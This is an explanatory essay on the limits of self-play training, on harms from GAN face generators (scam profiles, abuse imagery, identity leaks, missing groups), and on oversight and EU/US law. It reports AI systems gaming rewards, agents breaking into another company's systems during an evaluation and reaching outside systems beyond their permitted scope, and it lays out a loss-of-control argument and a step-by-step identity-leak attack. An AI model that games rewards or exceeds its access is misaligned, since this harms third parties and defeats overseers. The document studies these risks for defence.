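Later work has extended self-play to new tasks but has also confirmed that the gains tend to run out. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) cites several studies in which the gains stall or reverse over many rounds. One attributes this to a problem generator that learned to exploit its reward. Another describes self-improvement as sharpening, meaning that the model becomes more likely to give the answers it already favoured. The vote in R-Zero fits this description, since it can only select among answers that the Solver already produces.

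Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Survive or Collapse*, looked for the cause of instability by separating the filter that decides which tasks enter training from the reward for answering them. A strict filter kept training stable with every reward they tried, even one based only on the solver's agreement with itself. Without the filter, none of the rewards kept it stable. When the solver was rewarded for self-agreement, giving the proposer access to correct answers sped up collapse, because the cleaner tasks led the solver to a false consensus sooner. R-Zero also has a filter, but it selects problems by how far the Solver's answers agree and doesn't test whether the problems make sense. R-Zero's decline suggests that stability depends on what the filter checks as well as on having one.

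Other successors look for feedback outside the model. *Dr. Zero* (2026) trains search agents, language models that look things up, without human-written training questions. But its proposer and solver depend on a search engine, and people wrote much of what it finds. *G-Zero* (2026) applies self-play to open-ended writing, where no program can check the answer, and *J-Zero* (2026) adds a judge to the Challenger and the Solver. A judge that is itself a trained model has the same problem as the discriminator, because somebody has to establish that its standard of quality is right.

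"Zero data" in most of these names means no human-written training problems. The models had already learned language, mathematics and programming from human text before self-play began. Absolute Zero's results depend on this earlier training, since Llama gained only 3.2 points while a stronger model of similar size gained about 10. Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026) try to remove this dependence in *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*. Their generator searches the data that any kind of computer program could produce for data that will improve the learner, and neither network trains on natural data. They ask whether skill on natural data still rises predictably with computing power, and they call the method an initial proof of concept.

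### What people still choose

The self-play systems run without human-written problems, but people still choose the kinds of problem they work on. Zhao and colleagues chose Python, the three types of task and the list of forbidden packages. They also restricted tasks to programs that always give the same output, because random ones are harder to check. Huang, Yu and colleagues chose mathematics because its answers are objective enough to be decided by a vote, and they say that creative writing or dialogue would be difficult for R-Zero. They instruct the Challenger to write competition problems that fewer than 30 percent of advanced high-school students could solve. They also set the range of three to seven agreeing answers and the penalty for repetition, and removing that penalty lowered maths scores by about 3 points.

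The reward also depends only on what the checker tests. Python can confirm that a program returns the right number, but not that the number was worth computing. Zhao and colleagues reward their proposer for difficulty, so it could fill its training with hard but useless puzzles. Both teams used tests written by people to find out whether the practice had taught the models anything of value.

R-Zero also used those tests to decide when to stop training. Its main results come from the model after 45 updates, when the four-billion-parameter version did best. The rewards inside the loop measure agreement among the Solver's answers, and those answers can agree even as they get worse.

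## Which harms come from training and which from use?

Someone watching a training run can stop it, change its settings or throw away the result, but this prevents a harm only if they can notice a problem before people start using the generator. Fake profile pictures and sexual images usually come later, from people using a generator that works as its makers intended. Leaked identities and skewed output come from the data and the training, where a check could catch them. The risk of people losing control of the system altogether depends on what it can do besides make pictures.

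### Fake people on social media

Yang, Singh and Menczer (2024), in *Characteristics and prevalence of fake social media profiles with AI-generated faces*, collected 1,420 Twitter accounts with GAN-generated faces as profile pictures. The largest group, 1,066 accounts, reposted messages from a common set of accounts. Another 246 replied to strangers with fake screenshots of Elon Musk's posts, which steered readers to scam websites. A bot detector rated about three quarters of all the accounts as probably automated.

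To estimate how common such accounts are, the researchers relied on the fact that these GANs always put the eyes in the same place. They combined this test with visual inspection to check 254,275 users who had posted on one day in June 2023. They estimate that between 0.021 and 0.044 percent used a GAN-generated face, or roughly 50 to 110 accounts in the sample and about 10,000 accounts active on Twitter each day. This is a lower bound, because the method can miss faces from more advanced generators.

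*AI-Generated Faces in the Real World* (2024) points out that a generated picture doesn't prove that an account is fake. A fraudster without a GAN can take a picture from somewhere else, but GANs made this deception easier, since a made-up face usually has no owner who might recognise it. MIT Technology Review similarly wrote in 2018 that GANs hadn't created the problem of faked pornography but would make it worse.

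Supervising the training would not have prevented any of this. Yang and colleagues focus on StyleGAN, whose code is public and whose faces anyone can download from a website. Better training made the faces more useful to scammers, and the decision that mattered here was to publish the code.

### Can people spot a generated face?

In *AI-synthesized faces are indistinguishable from real faces and more trustworthy*, Nightingale and Farid (2022) tested whether viewers could tell generated faces from real ones. They used 400 faces from StyleGAN2 and 400 real ones, matched for age, race, gender and overall appearance. In the first experiment, 315 people each judged 128 faces and were right 48.2 percent of the time, slightly worse than guessing. In the second, 219 new participants learned about common flaws in generated faces beforehand and got feedback after every answer, and they were right 59.0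 percent of the time.

A third group of 223 people rated how trustworthy the faces looked, from 1 to 7. The generated faces scored 7.7 percent higher on average, according to Lancaster University's *AI generated faces are MORE trustworthy than real faces*. Smiling can't explain the difference, because more of the real faces were smiling (65.5 percent, against 58.8 percent of the generated ones). The researchers suggest that generated faces resemble an average face, which people tend to trust more.

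Later studies of newer generators have had mixed results. In *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs*, Kramer, Jones and colleagues (2025) used ChatGPT, which passed their descriptions to the diffusion model DALL·E. Participants recognised only about 20 percent of the generated faces as generated. In *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*, Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues (2026) used faces from Adobe Firefly, also a diffusion model, and participants did much better. *What you see is not what you get anymore* cites a far larger study, in which 50,444 participants were about 75 percent accurate.

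| Source | Generator | Participants | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nightingale and Farid, no training | StyleGAN2 (a GAN) | 315 | 48.2% |
| Nightingale and Farid, training and feedback | StyleGAN2 (a GAN) | 219 | 59.0% |
| Kramer and colleagues | ChatGPT with DALL·E | 110 | 43% |
| Ivory and colleagues | Adobe Firefly | 172 | 65.5% |
| Study cited in *What you see is not what you get anymore* | Midjourney, Stable Diffusion, Firefly | 50,444 | about 75% |

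The tests differed too much to rank the generators by these percentages. Kramer and colleagues adjusted the brightness, colour and blur of their generated faces to match the real photographs. Ivory and colleagues showed people labelled examples first, and the largest study included full-figure shots and group scenes. All the participants knew that some pictures were fake. Ivory and colleagues note that people outside a laboratory have less reason to be suspicious, so they may well miss more fakes.

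The newer generators give users more control than StyleGAN2 does. A StyleGAN2 user typically can't specify the gender, ethnicity or background of a face, and can only generate another one. With ChatGPT, Kramer and colleagues could specify all of these, and in a further experiment they made pictures of celebrities. A fake photograph of a known person can hurt that person directly, whereas a StyleGAN2 face mostly helps someone adopt a false identity.

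Nightingale and Farid consider the "liar's dividend" perhaps the largest threat. Once people know that any recording could be fake, a politician caught on tape can claim that the tape is fake. Even perfect detection of fakes in a laboratory wouldn't solve this problem. The harm can occur without any generated image, so no check on a particular model would prevent it.

### Sexual images, and the generators behind them now

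The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a UK organisation that looks for child sexual abuse material online, has published the clearest recent figures on sexual misuse. Its analysts assessed 6,310 illegal AI-generated images in the first half of 2026, 40 percent more than in the whole of 2025, according to the Free Press Journal's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (2026). The IWF (2026) reports that some showed children under two. A service that helps children block intimate pictures of themselves received 420 reports of images the children believed were faked or manipulated, compared with 397 in all of 2025.

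The 2026 figure covers still images only. The 2025 total of 8,029, from *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse material reached record high in 2025* (Henrys, 2026), includes videos, so comparing them would wrongly suggest a fall. Both numbers count what analysts found and assessed, so a more thorough search would raise them even if offenders made no more images.

These totals don't separate GANs from other generators, but GANs probably made few of the new images. *DeepfakeGenome* (2026) catalogues methods for making fake faces. Its entries from 2019 to 2021 are mostly GANs, while the most recent are diffusion models, autoregressive models (which build a picture piece by piece) and commercial systems whose design is secret. *Zero-Shot Visual Deepfake Detection* (2025) attributes the shift toward diffusion models partly to their more varied and stable output, and *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5*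 (2026) adds that text prompts made image generation easier for many people to use. The difficulty of training GANs, which researchers spent years trying to reduce, may therefore be one reason that people who misused them also moved to other tools.

An offender can also train a general image model further so that it produces abuse material. The harm then comes from a training run, but the offender is the one supervising it. Supervising the original run can't prevent this, though the model's developers can make it harder by choosing what data to train the model on and whether to release it. The IWF's head of policy asks for something close to this when she says that companies must build tools "which cannot be abused this way".

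### Faces that leak from the training set

Some harms do originate in training. Webster, Rabin and colleagues (2021), in *This Person (Probably) Exists. Identity Membership Attacks Against GAN Generated Faces*, showed that a generator can reveal whose photographs it learned from, even if it copies none of them. Their attacker has a list of people who might be in the training set, and other photographs of those people. The attack works like this:

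1. Train a network on the attacker's photographs to recognise everyone on the list.
2. Generate twice as many faces as there are people on the list.
3. Have the recognition network assign each generated face to a person.
4. Count the faces assigned to each person, and suspect everyone whose count exceeds a threshold.

With 8,631 people on the list, the attacker generates about 17,000 faces, an average of two per person. In the strict version of the test, a person becomes a suspect if more than 20 of those faces are matched to them. A generator that had learned only what faces look like in general should rarely produce the same person's face that often.

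The table gives the strict test's results for StyleGAN. Each person in the training set had roughly 350 photographs.

| People in training set | Random guesses that are right | Suspects who were in the training set | Training-set people the attack found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.35% | 24.6% | 56.7% |
| 58 | 0.67% | 40.5% | 51.7% |
| 111 | 1.29% | 69.5% | 36.9% |
| 220 | 2.55% | 75.5% | 16.8% |
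| 440 | 5.10% | 42.9% | 2.7% |
| 880 | 10.2% | 14.3% | 0.3% |

With 111 people in the training set, the attack flags 59 suspects, 41 of them correctly. With 880, it flags 21, three of them correctly, which is hardly better than guessing. A larger group therefore protects its members, unless some appear far more often than others. When Webster and colleagues trained StyleGAN on 2,000 people with 20 photographs each and 80 people with 300 each, 18 of the attack's 32 suspects belonged to the 80. Guessing would have been right less than 1 percent of the time.

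The attacker needs a good list of candidates, and these tests assumed the worst case, in which the list includes everyone in the training set. That is plausible for a company that wants to know which of its customers also use a competitor. Webster and colleagues have a similar worry about medical data, because being in a hospital's training set may reveal a diagnosis.

Watching the run would have reduced this harm. After about 17,000 iterations, StyleGAN's FID stopped improving but the attack kept getting more precise. Stopping the run then would have reduced the leak without lowering image quality. FID doesn't measure the leak, so a supervisor has to run the attack on saved checkpoints to find out how bad it is. Webster and colleagues also recommend including more people in the training set and a more even number of photographs per person, which someone has to arrange before training. By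 2021, attempts to build formal privacy guarantees into GANs had reduced image quality too much to replace these measures.

### Groups that disappear from the output

Uneven data can also have the opposite effect, making the generator drop people who appear rarely. In *Imperfect ImaGANation*, Jain, Olmo and colleagues (2020) trained GANs on 17,245 headshots of engineering professors at US universities, most of them white men. They asked paid annotators to classify real and generated faces by skin colour and by whether the features looked masculine or feminine.

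Annotators classified 24 percent of the real headshots as non-white, compared with 1.33 percent of the faces from DCGAN and 11.33 percent of those from ProGAN, a newer design. The share of feminine faces fell from 20 percent to 6.67 percent with DCGAN. Annotators also agreed less about DCGAN's non-white and feminine faces than about the others, which Jain and colleagues take as a sign of poorer quality.

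The proposed mechanism is mode collapse. The discriminator rarely receives a generated face from a small group, so it gives the generator little feedback on how to make one. The generator gets more feedback on majority faces and improves on those first. Majority faces alone can then pass the discriminator, and the generator produces even fewer faces from the small group.

The samples were small, with 50 real headshots and 150 generated ones per GAN, and DCGAN produced only two non-white faces. A different sample of 50 real headshots could easily have moved their 24 percent figure by six points. DCGAN's drop is too large for that to explain, but the exact size of ProGAN's is uncertain. The effect was smaller when Microsoft's face classifier, rather than people, judged gender in 5,000 images per model. It classified 16.5 percent of the real faces as female, compared with 11.8 percent of DCGAN's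 and about 15 percent of ProGAN's. The amplification therefore depends on the method, and better training can reduce it.

R3GAN's paired loss might reduce it further, but the digit combinations it recovered were all equally common, so that test doesn't show how the loss would affect a group that makes up a few percent of the data. Even a perfect GAN would only have reproduced the professors' own 24 percent, because the rest of the imbalance was in the data before training began.

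People have also corrected the output afterwards. For *Capturing variability in children's faces*, a researcher hand-picked 80 to 100 children's faces from each of five perceived racial groups among StyleGAN2's random output, to counter the model's tendency to generate white faces. This produced a balanced set of 500 pictures, but the generator is still as skewed for everyone else who uses it.

A supervisor could have caught the shift during training by counting the faces in each group at every checkpoint. A program can do most of the counting once somebody has decided which groups matter. Similarly, when CycleGAN added tumours to brain scans or removed them, the losses did not reveal the changes, but a targeted test would have.

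### The argument for loss of control

The most far-reaching worry about machines that train themselves goes beyond any single bad image. Its argument has four premises:

1. The system improves without people.
2. Its improvement has no ceiling.
3. It gains the means to act in the world.
4. Nobody can stop it.

If all four premises are true, people can't prevent whatever the system ends up doing. That is a disaster only if what it does is harmful, which needs a separate argument. But the second premise claims more than the argument requires, because a ceiling protects people only if it is low enough that the system can't get around their controls.

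For an image GAN, the first premise is only partly true, because people still tune and repair the training. The second is false for the standard game, which rewards only matching the data. The third is also false, because a trained generator can't open a file, send a message or start another program, and it has no goal beyond the loss used to train it. Even when CycleGAN hid photographs in the maps it generated, the effect was confined to the images.

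The fourth premise is false during training, because anybody with access to the computer can end the run. It is closer to true after publication. No one can recall every copy of StyleGAN, so its makers can't control how people use it. That loss of control is real, but it is over other people rather than the machine.

**Agents trained by self-play.** The answers are less reassuring for language-model agents that learn from tasks they set themselves and can use tools. The first premise is again partly true. The second is unsettled, because R-Zero's gains reversed after a few rounds, while the larger Absolute Zero models were still improving when their experiment ended. The third can be true from the start, because developers deliberately give agents tools. An agent that can run code or search the web during training can also do damage then, so its harms can no longer be sorted by whether they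 come from training or use.

Whether people can stop such an agent depends on how well they have isolated it and how soon they notice. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, according to an August report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. OpenAI contained its agents, but identified them as the likely attackers only about a week after the attack had ended. The agents were based on language models, not GANs, so the incident is not evidence about adversarial generative training. It supports the third premise and a weaker version of the fourth, that people may act too late. It also shows that the first two premises matter less than they seem, because agents can exceed their permitted scope without improving themselves or having limitless ability.

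### A harmless run can still produce a harmful model

One objection is that examining the training run misses the point, because a run in which nothing goes wrong can still produce a dangerous model. StyleGAN2's training harmed nobody on Twitter, but scammers there later used the faces it generated. Similarly, an agent might learn to write and run small programs in a sealed environment, where the worst it can do is cause a crash, and a customer might then connect it to a company's live computers. A training run without problems is therefore evidence only about the conditions it covered.

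The reply is right about that, but the argument for loss of control over image GANs still fails, because a person has to make and post a harmful StyleGAN2 picture. The reply is stronger for agents, which may take a harmful step without anyone deciding on it once someone has connected the tools. A developer can test for this before release by giving the finished model the same tools and permissions that its users will give it. Supervising only the training would not include this test.

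## What oversight fits each degree of autonomy?

A developer can prevent some harms long before testing the finished model, and a platform can still limit others after somebody has misused it. Early decisions are easier to reverse. A developer loses some time by deleting a bad data set, but nobody can recall a generator that thousands of people have downloaded. When a program takes over tuning or retraining, people also stop looking at the work along the way, so the developer has to add other checks for the problems those people used to notice.

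### Where a person can act

| Decision | What people look at | Who can stop what | Harm it can prevent | Harm it can't prevent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approving data | Permissions, number of pictures per person and per group | The project's lead can remove pictures or refuse the whole set | Part of the risk of identity leaks and missing groups | Misuse of a well-made generator |
| Setting limits on a run | Planned time, cost and access to other systems | The computers' operator can refuse or end the job | Runaway cost, and damage by a tuning program with too much access | Faults that arise within the limits |
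| Monitoring the run | Image scores and tests on saved checkpoints | An engineer or an automatic rule can pause training | Leaks that grow during training, and time wasted after a collapse | Faults that nobody measures |
| Accepting a checkpoint | Sample images and test results | A reviewer can reject the model | Release of a generator with a known fault | Later retraining or misuse by others |
| Releasing the model | Who will get it, and in what form | The developer's management can withhold or restrict it | Easy access for people who would misuse it | Misuse of copies already in circulation |
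| Tracing outputs | Watermarks, account records and complaints | A provider can block a user, and a platform can remove a post | Further spread and repeat offences | The first publication |

A limit on a training run works best when it is enforced from outside the training program. A bug can keep the program running past an iteration limit in its own code, but whoever operates the computers can end the job after a fixed time, whatever the program is doing.

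The number of images a reviewer looks at determines which faults they are likely to find. A fault in 1 percent of images has a 63 percent chance of appearing among 100 random images and a 95 percent chance among 300. A fault in one image in 1,000 has a 95 percent chance of appearing only among about 3,000. A person can look through 300 portraits in 15 minutes, but finding rare faults requires a program, and someone has to think of a fault before a program can search for it.

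How a generator is released determines how much control its developer keeps. If users send requests to the developer's server, the developer can refuse some requests, record who made each picture and switch the generator off. Users who download the network's weights can use it however they like, including training it further on pictures the developer would not have approved.

### Marking and tracing the output

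Once a picture is circulating, tracing it to a generator usually depends on a mark. The simplest is a label in the file's metadata, the information stored alongside the pixels, but a screenshot doesn't copy the label. An invisible watermark changes the pixels slightly, in a pattern that a detector can read.

Suppose the pattern encodes a secret string of 48 bits, and the detector reports a match when it reads at least 41 of them correctly. In an unmarked photograph, each bit matches by luck half the time, so the chance of a false match is

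$$\sum_{i=41}^{48}\binom{48}{i}2^{-48}\approx 3\times10^{-7}$$

The threshold allows up to seven wrong bits in case someone compresses or crops the picture. A platform that checked 100 million real photographs a day would wrongly flag about 30 of them.

If a separate program adds the watermark after generation, anyone with the source code can delete that step. In *Artificial Fingerprinting for Generative Models*, Yu, Skripniuk and colleagues (2021) put the mark into the training photographs instead, and the generators they trained reproduced it in their images, so deleting a line of code isn't enough to remove it. But the mark also has to survive ordinary handling such as JPEG compression, which CycleGAN's hidden patterns did not.

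A watermark is good evidence that a picture came from a particular generator, although someone might copy one onto a real photograph to discredit it. A picture without a watermark may still be generated, because a scammer can damage the watermark or use a generator that doesn't add one.

### Can people monitor a machine?

Most of these checks rely on a person recognising a problem when shown it and then acting. Experiments with automated aids give some reason to doubt that people will do so. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students monitor gauges during a simulated flight, some with a program that announced important events. When the program missed an event, the students using it responded correctly 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for students without it. Those using the program also followed its wrong advice, although they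 had been told in training that the gauges were always right.

Expertise reduces automation bias without removing it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside a suggested category that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced readers chose the correct category about 80 percent of the time when the suggestion was right and 20 percent when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82 and 46 percent. An engineer who sees a good FID may be just as slow to question the images used to compute it.

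People may also have too little time to intervene. BigGAN's image quality could collapse within a few hundred iterations. If 200,000 iterations take two days, 300 take just over four minutes, so an engineer could miss the collapse during a short break. Missing it does little harm with a GAN, because the images are still on the developer's computers and an earlier checkpoint survives. But an agent that can reach other systems may do lasting damage in that time.

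One option is to make stopping the default. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), OpenAI's new controls halt a flagged process if staff can't clear the alert within 30 minutes. A slow or absent supervisor then delays the work instead of letting a problem continue. An agent can still do a lot in half an hour, so pausing first and investigating afterwards would be safer.

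Automatic stops can also be triggered by false alarms. If a program runs ten independent tests every day, each with a 2 percent chance of a false alarm, at least one will go off on about 18 percent of days, or 67 days a year. If real faults occur twice a year, about 97 percent of the days with an alarm will have no real fault, and the supervisor may start clearing alarms without looking. The developer can measure how closely the supervisor is checking by planting known faults and counting how many are caught, as airports do when they insert images of weapons into X-ray pictures of luggage. Reviewers can also judge sample images before seeing the program's score, so that they form their own opinion.

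### A face generator at three degrees of autonomy

Suppose a company sells advertisers portraits of invented people. It trains a GAN on 70,000 licensed photographs, 24 percent of which show people from ethnic minorities.

Suppose first that two engineers tune the model by hand, choosing the penalty strength, looking at samples every day and picking the final checkpoint. They would probably notice a collapse or a face with three ears, but they could easily miss a privacy leak or a slow loss of minority faces because they are looking for realism. So before training, the company needs a record of permission for each photograph and a limit on how many show the same person. Someone who didn't tune the model should then test the few candidate checkpoints for identity leaks, count the faces in each group and look through 300 samples. After that, the company can offer portraits through its own website,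 watermark them and record which account made each one.

Now suppose a program takes over the tuning, trains 100 models and keeps the one with the lowest FID. Nobody looks at samples every day any more, and a full review would take 333 hours, assuming 20 checkpoints per run, 300 images per checkpoint and two seconds per image. The company therefore has to write its limits into the search. The program should discard every checkpoint that leaks identities or produces too few minority faces before it compares FIDs. Otherwise it will choose a leaky model whenever that model has the best score.

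The chosen model also needs a new test, because picking the lowest of many noisy scores favours models that scored well by luck. If all 100 models had a true FID of 5 and the measurement error had a standard deviation of 0.2, the lowest measured score would be about 4.5 on average. The company should score new images from the chosen model and also use a measure that played no part in the search, such as human judgement.

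The search program needs a computing budget and a log of every run, including failed ones. If the tuner is a language-model agent, it also needs restricted permissions, because an agent that can edit the training code might be able to edit the tests too.

Finally, suppose the company retrains the model every week on photographs that customers upload, and a program puts each new version online. Approval of the original photographs doesn't cover later ones, so each new batch needs a check for missing permissions, too many pictures of one person, and pictures that somebody planted to change the output. It also needs a check for generated faces, because a model that trains on its own output tends to get worse. The company's own watermark can help find these faces.

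Comparing each version only with the previous one would miss a slow decline. If the share of minority faces starts at 24 percent and shrinks by 1 percent of its value each week, it falls to 14 percent after a year, although no weekly drop exceeds a quarter of a percentage point. The company therefore needs a fixed set of real photographs that never enters training, and fixed minimum scores that every version must reach.

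Oversight also requires keeping earlier versions of the model, naming a person who can restore one, and holding back any version that fails a test until that person decides whether to use it. If somebody withdraws permission for their photograph, leaving it out of the next round of training doesn't change the versions already trained on it, so those have to be deleted too.

This extra testing would not stop a customer from using a portrait in a scam. To prevent that, the company relies on its account records, its watermark and its power to block users, no matter how much of the training is automated.

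### What the law requires in December 2026

Most duties in the EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, apply to selling or using a system. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a system reaches the market, except for tests in real-world conditions (Osborne Clarke, 2026). *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changes several dates in the Act and adds a ban on certain sexual images, but keeps this exemption.

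| Rule | Who has the duty | What it concerns | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 10: quality of training data | Providers of high-risk systems | Training | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| AI Act, Article 14: human oversight | Providers of high-risk systems | Design, for oversight during use | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| AI Act, Article 50(2): marking synthetic content | Providers of generators | Output | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |
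| AI Act, Article 50(4): disclosing deepfakes | Professional users | Use | 2 August 2026 |
| AI Act, Article 5: new ban on sexual images | Providers and professional users | Sale and use | 2 December 2026 |
| TAKE IT DOWN Act: crime of publication | Anyone who publishes | Use | 19 May 2025 |
| TAKE IT DOWN Act: removal on request | Platforms | Hosting | 19 May 2026 |

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar. They should also remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on the output. The experiments with students and radiologists suggest that awareness alone won't be enough.

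The Omnibus moves Article 14's starting date to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment and border control, and to 2 August 2028 for products under EU safety law, such as medical devices. It doesn't change the article's wording. The imaginary company's portrait generator is in neither category. A GAN that converts brain scans for diagnosis would probably count as a medical device, and its maker would also have to meet Article 10's standards for training data. Article 15 also requires makers of high-risk systems that keep learning after release to reduce the risk that biased output will influence later input, which is one of the dangers of weekly retraining.

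The portrait generator falls under Article 50, so its provider must mark the images in a machine-readable format that makes them detectable as artificial. This duty began on 2 August 2026, but systems already on the market by then have until 2 December 2026, as the European Audiovisual Observatory's *The 2026 revision of the AI Act* notes. The duty applies to both GANs and diffusion models because it doesn't depend on how the provider trained the generator.

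Professional users must separately disclose that a deepfake is artificial. But the Act defines a deepfake as content that resembles existing people, objects, places or events, so an invented face may not count, even on a fraudulent account.

From 2 December 2026, Article 5 bans systems that make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their explicit consent, and systems that make child sexual abuse material. A provider may not sell a system intended for this, or one that lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards when such images are "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome". The Omnibus lists a system's training as one of the things that can make the outcome foreseeable, and includes data cleaning and output filters among the possible safeguards. This gives providers a reason to act during training. However, no authority has to approve the training run, and the European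 Union states that the ban shouldn't prevent providers from developing the technical capability.

A professional user breaks the ban only by using a system for the purpose of making such images. The Act's duties don't apply to private individuals who use AI for purely personal reasons, so criminal law has to deal with them.

In the United States, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish intimate images of an identifiable person without consent, including realistic computer-made images, which it calls digital forgeries. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or three if the victim is a child. Platforms that host users' posts must remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the victim and make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies. An altered copy may require a new request. The Federal Trade Commission enforces the removal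 rule. The Act places no duty on whoever trained the generator.

### Proposals to supervise training itself

Some AI developers want to add checks before and during training. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, which rewards one of the most capable models for completing tasks. Ideally, the documentation would amount to a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI would require the argument earlier, while the model is still learning. It calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or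 nuclear power.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) divides a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. For the portrait generator, one objective might be that customers can't find out whose photographs it was trained on. The argument could be that no person appears often enough in the data to stand out, and the evidence would be the results of identity attacks on the released checkpoint. The scope would have to include the condition that customers can reach the model only through the website, because someone with the weights could try other attacks.

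The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* details the proposed safeguards. Developers would review training data partly by hand and penalise models that exploit flaws in their tests. They would look for gaps in the sandbox, the closed environment that contains the run, by having checkpoints from the run try to break out. They would also keep tamper-proof records of the agents' activity and set up an alert that calls a person on duty and automatically pauses the run. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the model's later use.

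OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that by 18 November the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, and another before public release. The company also trained frontier models without live internet access. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi had doubted that the September guidelines would be enough, but thought fully implementing them would be a big improvement.

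The main reason for supervising these runs is that the models can act while they train. In August 2026, after an unreleased model had reached outside systems during a test, OpenAI paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks and wrote that developing and testing models internally becomes riskier as the models become more capable. That reason for supervision doesn't apply to an ordinary GAN, whose generator can only produce images during training, but it does apply to any language-model agent that tunes the GAN.

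Ordinary GANs are also far too small for the rules that such companies already follow. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers frontier models under a California law and general-purpose models with systemic risk under the AI Act. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model belongs in that class if its training took more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations, and the California threshold is $10^{26}$. R3GAN's training on ImageNet took about 5,000 hours on H100 processors, which can do roughly $10^{15}$ operations per second at their peak. That gives at most

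$$5{,}000\times3{,}600\times10^{15}=1.8\times10^{22}$$

operations, less than one five-hundredth of the EU threshold.

Other proposals are based on capability rather than size. *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) called on OpenAI's behalf for mandatory national safety rules based on what models can do. On 30 November, OpenAI's two leaders proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities, with developers showing sufficient safeguards before they build more powerful systems. *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (News, 2026) reports that the first limit would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. The common benchmark would include perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. An image GAN has no perplexity score because it doesn't predict text.

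Some of the safeguards are still useful for GANs, though cutting a GAN off from the internet would add little. CycleGAN's hidden photographs, like an agent's exploitation of a flawed test, are a reason to review the data, keep reliable records and examine how a model got its good score.

### The case against heavier rules

Extra checks take money and time, and small teams have the least of both. Goodfellow wrote his first GAN in about an hour, and a safety case would have taken far longer than the experiment. Huang and colleagues couldn't afford repeated runs of R3GAN, so a rule requiring several runs for every model would have made their research harder to publish. The European Union concluded that late standards had made complying with the AI Act more burdensome for companies than expected, and gave this as a reason for the Omnibus.

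OpenAI says that pausing its training put it at a competitive disadvantage, and it cites this in arguing for common standards, so that a cautious company wouldn't fall behind its rivals. That argument hardly applies to a university laboratory training a small image generator.

Heavier rules could also discourage open research, which has exposed some of the harms that oversight is meant to catch. Webster and colleagues could study identity leaks in StyleGAN because its code was public, but that openness also let scammers use its faces. Restricting who may train a GAN would do little about the copies scammers already have, and it would immediately limit researchers. Testing a model before publishing its weights is a smaller burden and can reveal a leak before copies spread beyond the developer's control.

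Enforcement is the weakest part of most proposals. OpenAI's proposal of 30 November leaves open how anyone would enforce its limits and what governments would do, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). InfoCom adds that outsiders can't verify the company's published perplexity figures, because they come from internal code. A rule about training is even harder to enforce against someone who retrains an image model on a home computer.

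EU law has gaps as well. Paul, Weiss' *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus* notes that the European Commission's guidelines on Article 50 were still a draft when the Omnibus appeared in July 2026, although the article's duties were about to begin. *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), by the digital-rights network EDRi, welcomes the survival of the public register for systems that providers have classified as not high-risk. But it objects that providers now have to enter less information, which will make those systems harder for civil society to track.

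Weak enforcement is a reason to impose duties that authorities can check. An inspector can test whether a website's portraits carry a watermark without knowing anything about the training run. Under the TAKE IT DOWN Act, a platform must remove an intimate image after a valid request even if nobody knows which generator made it.
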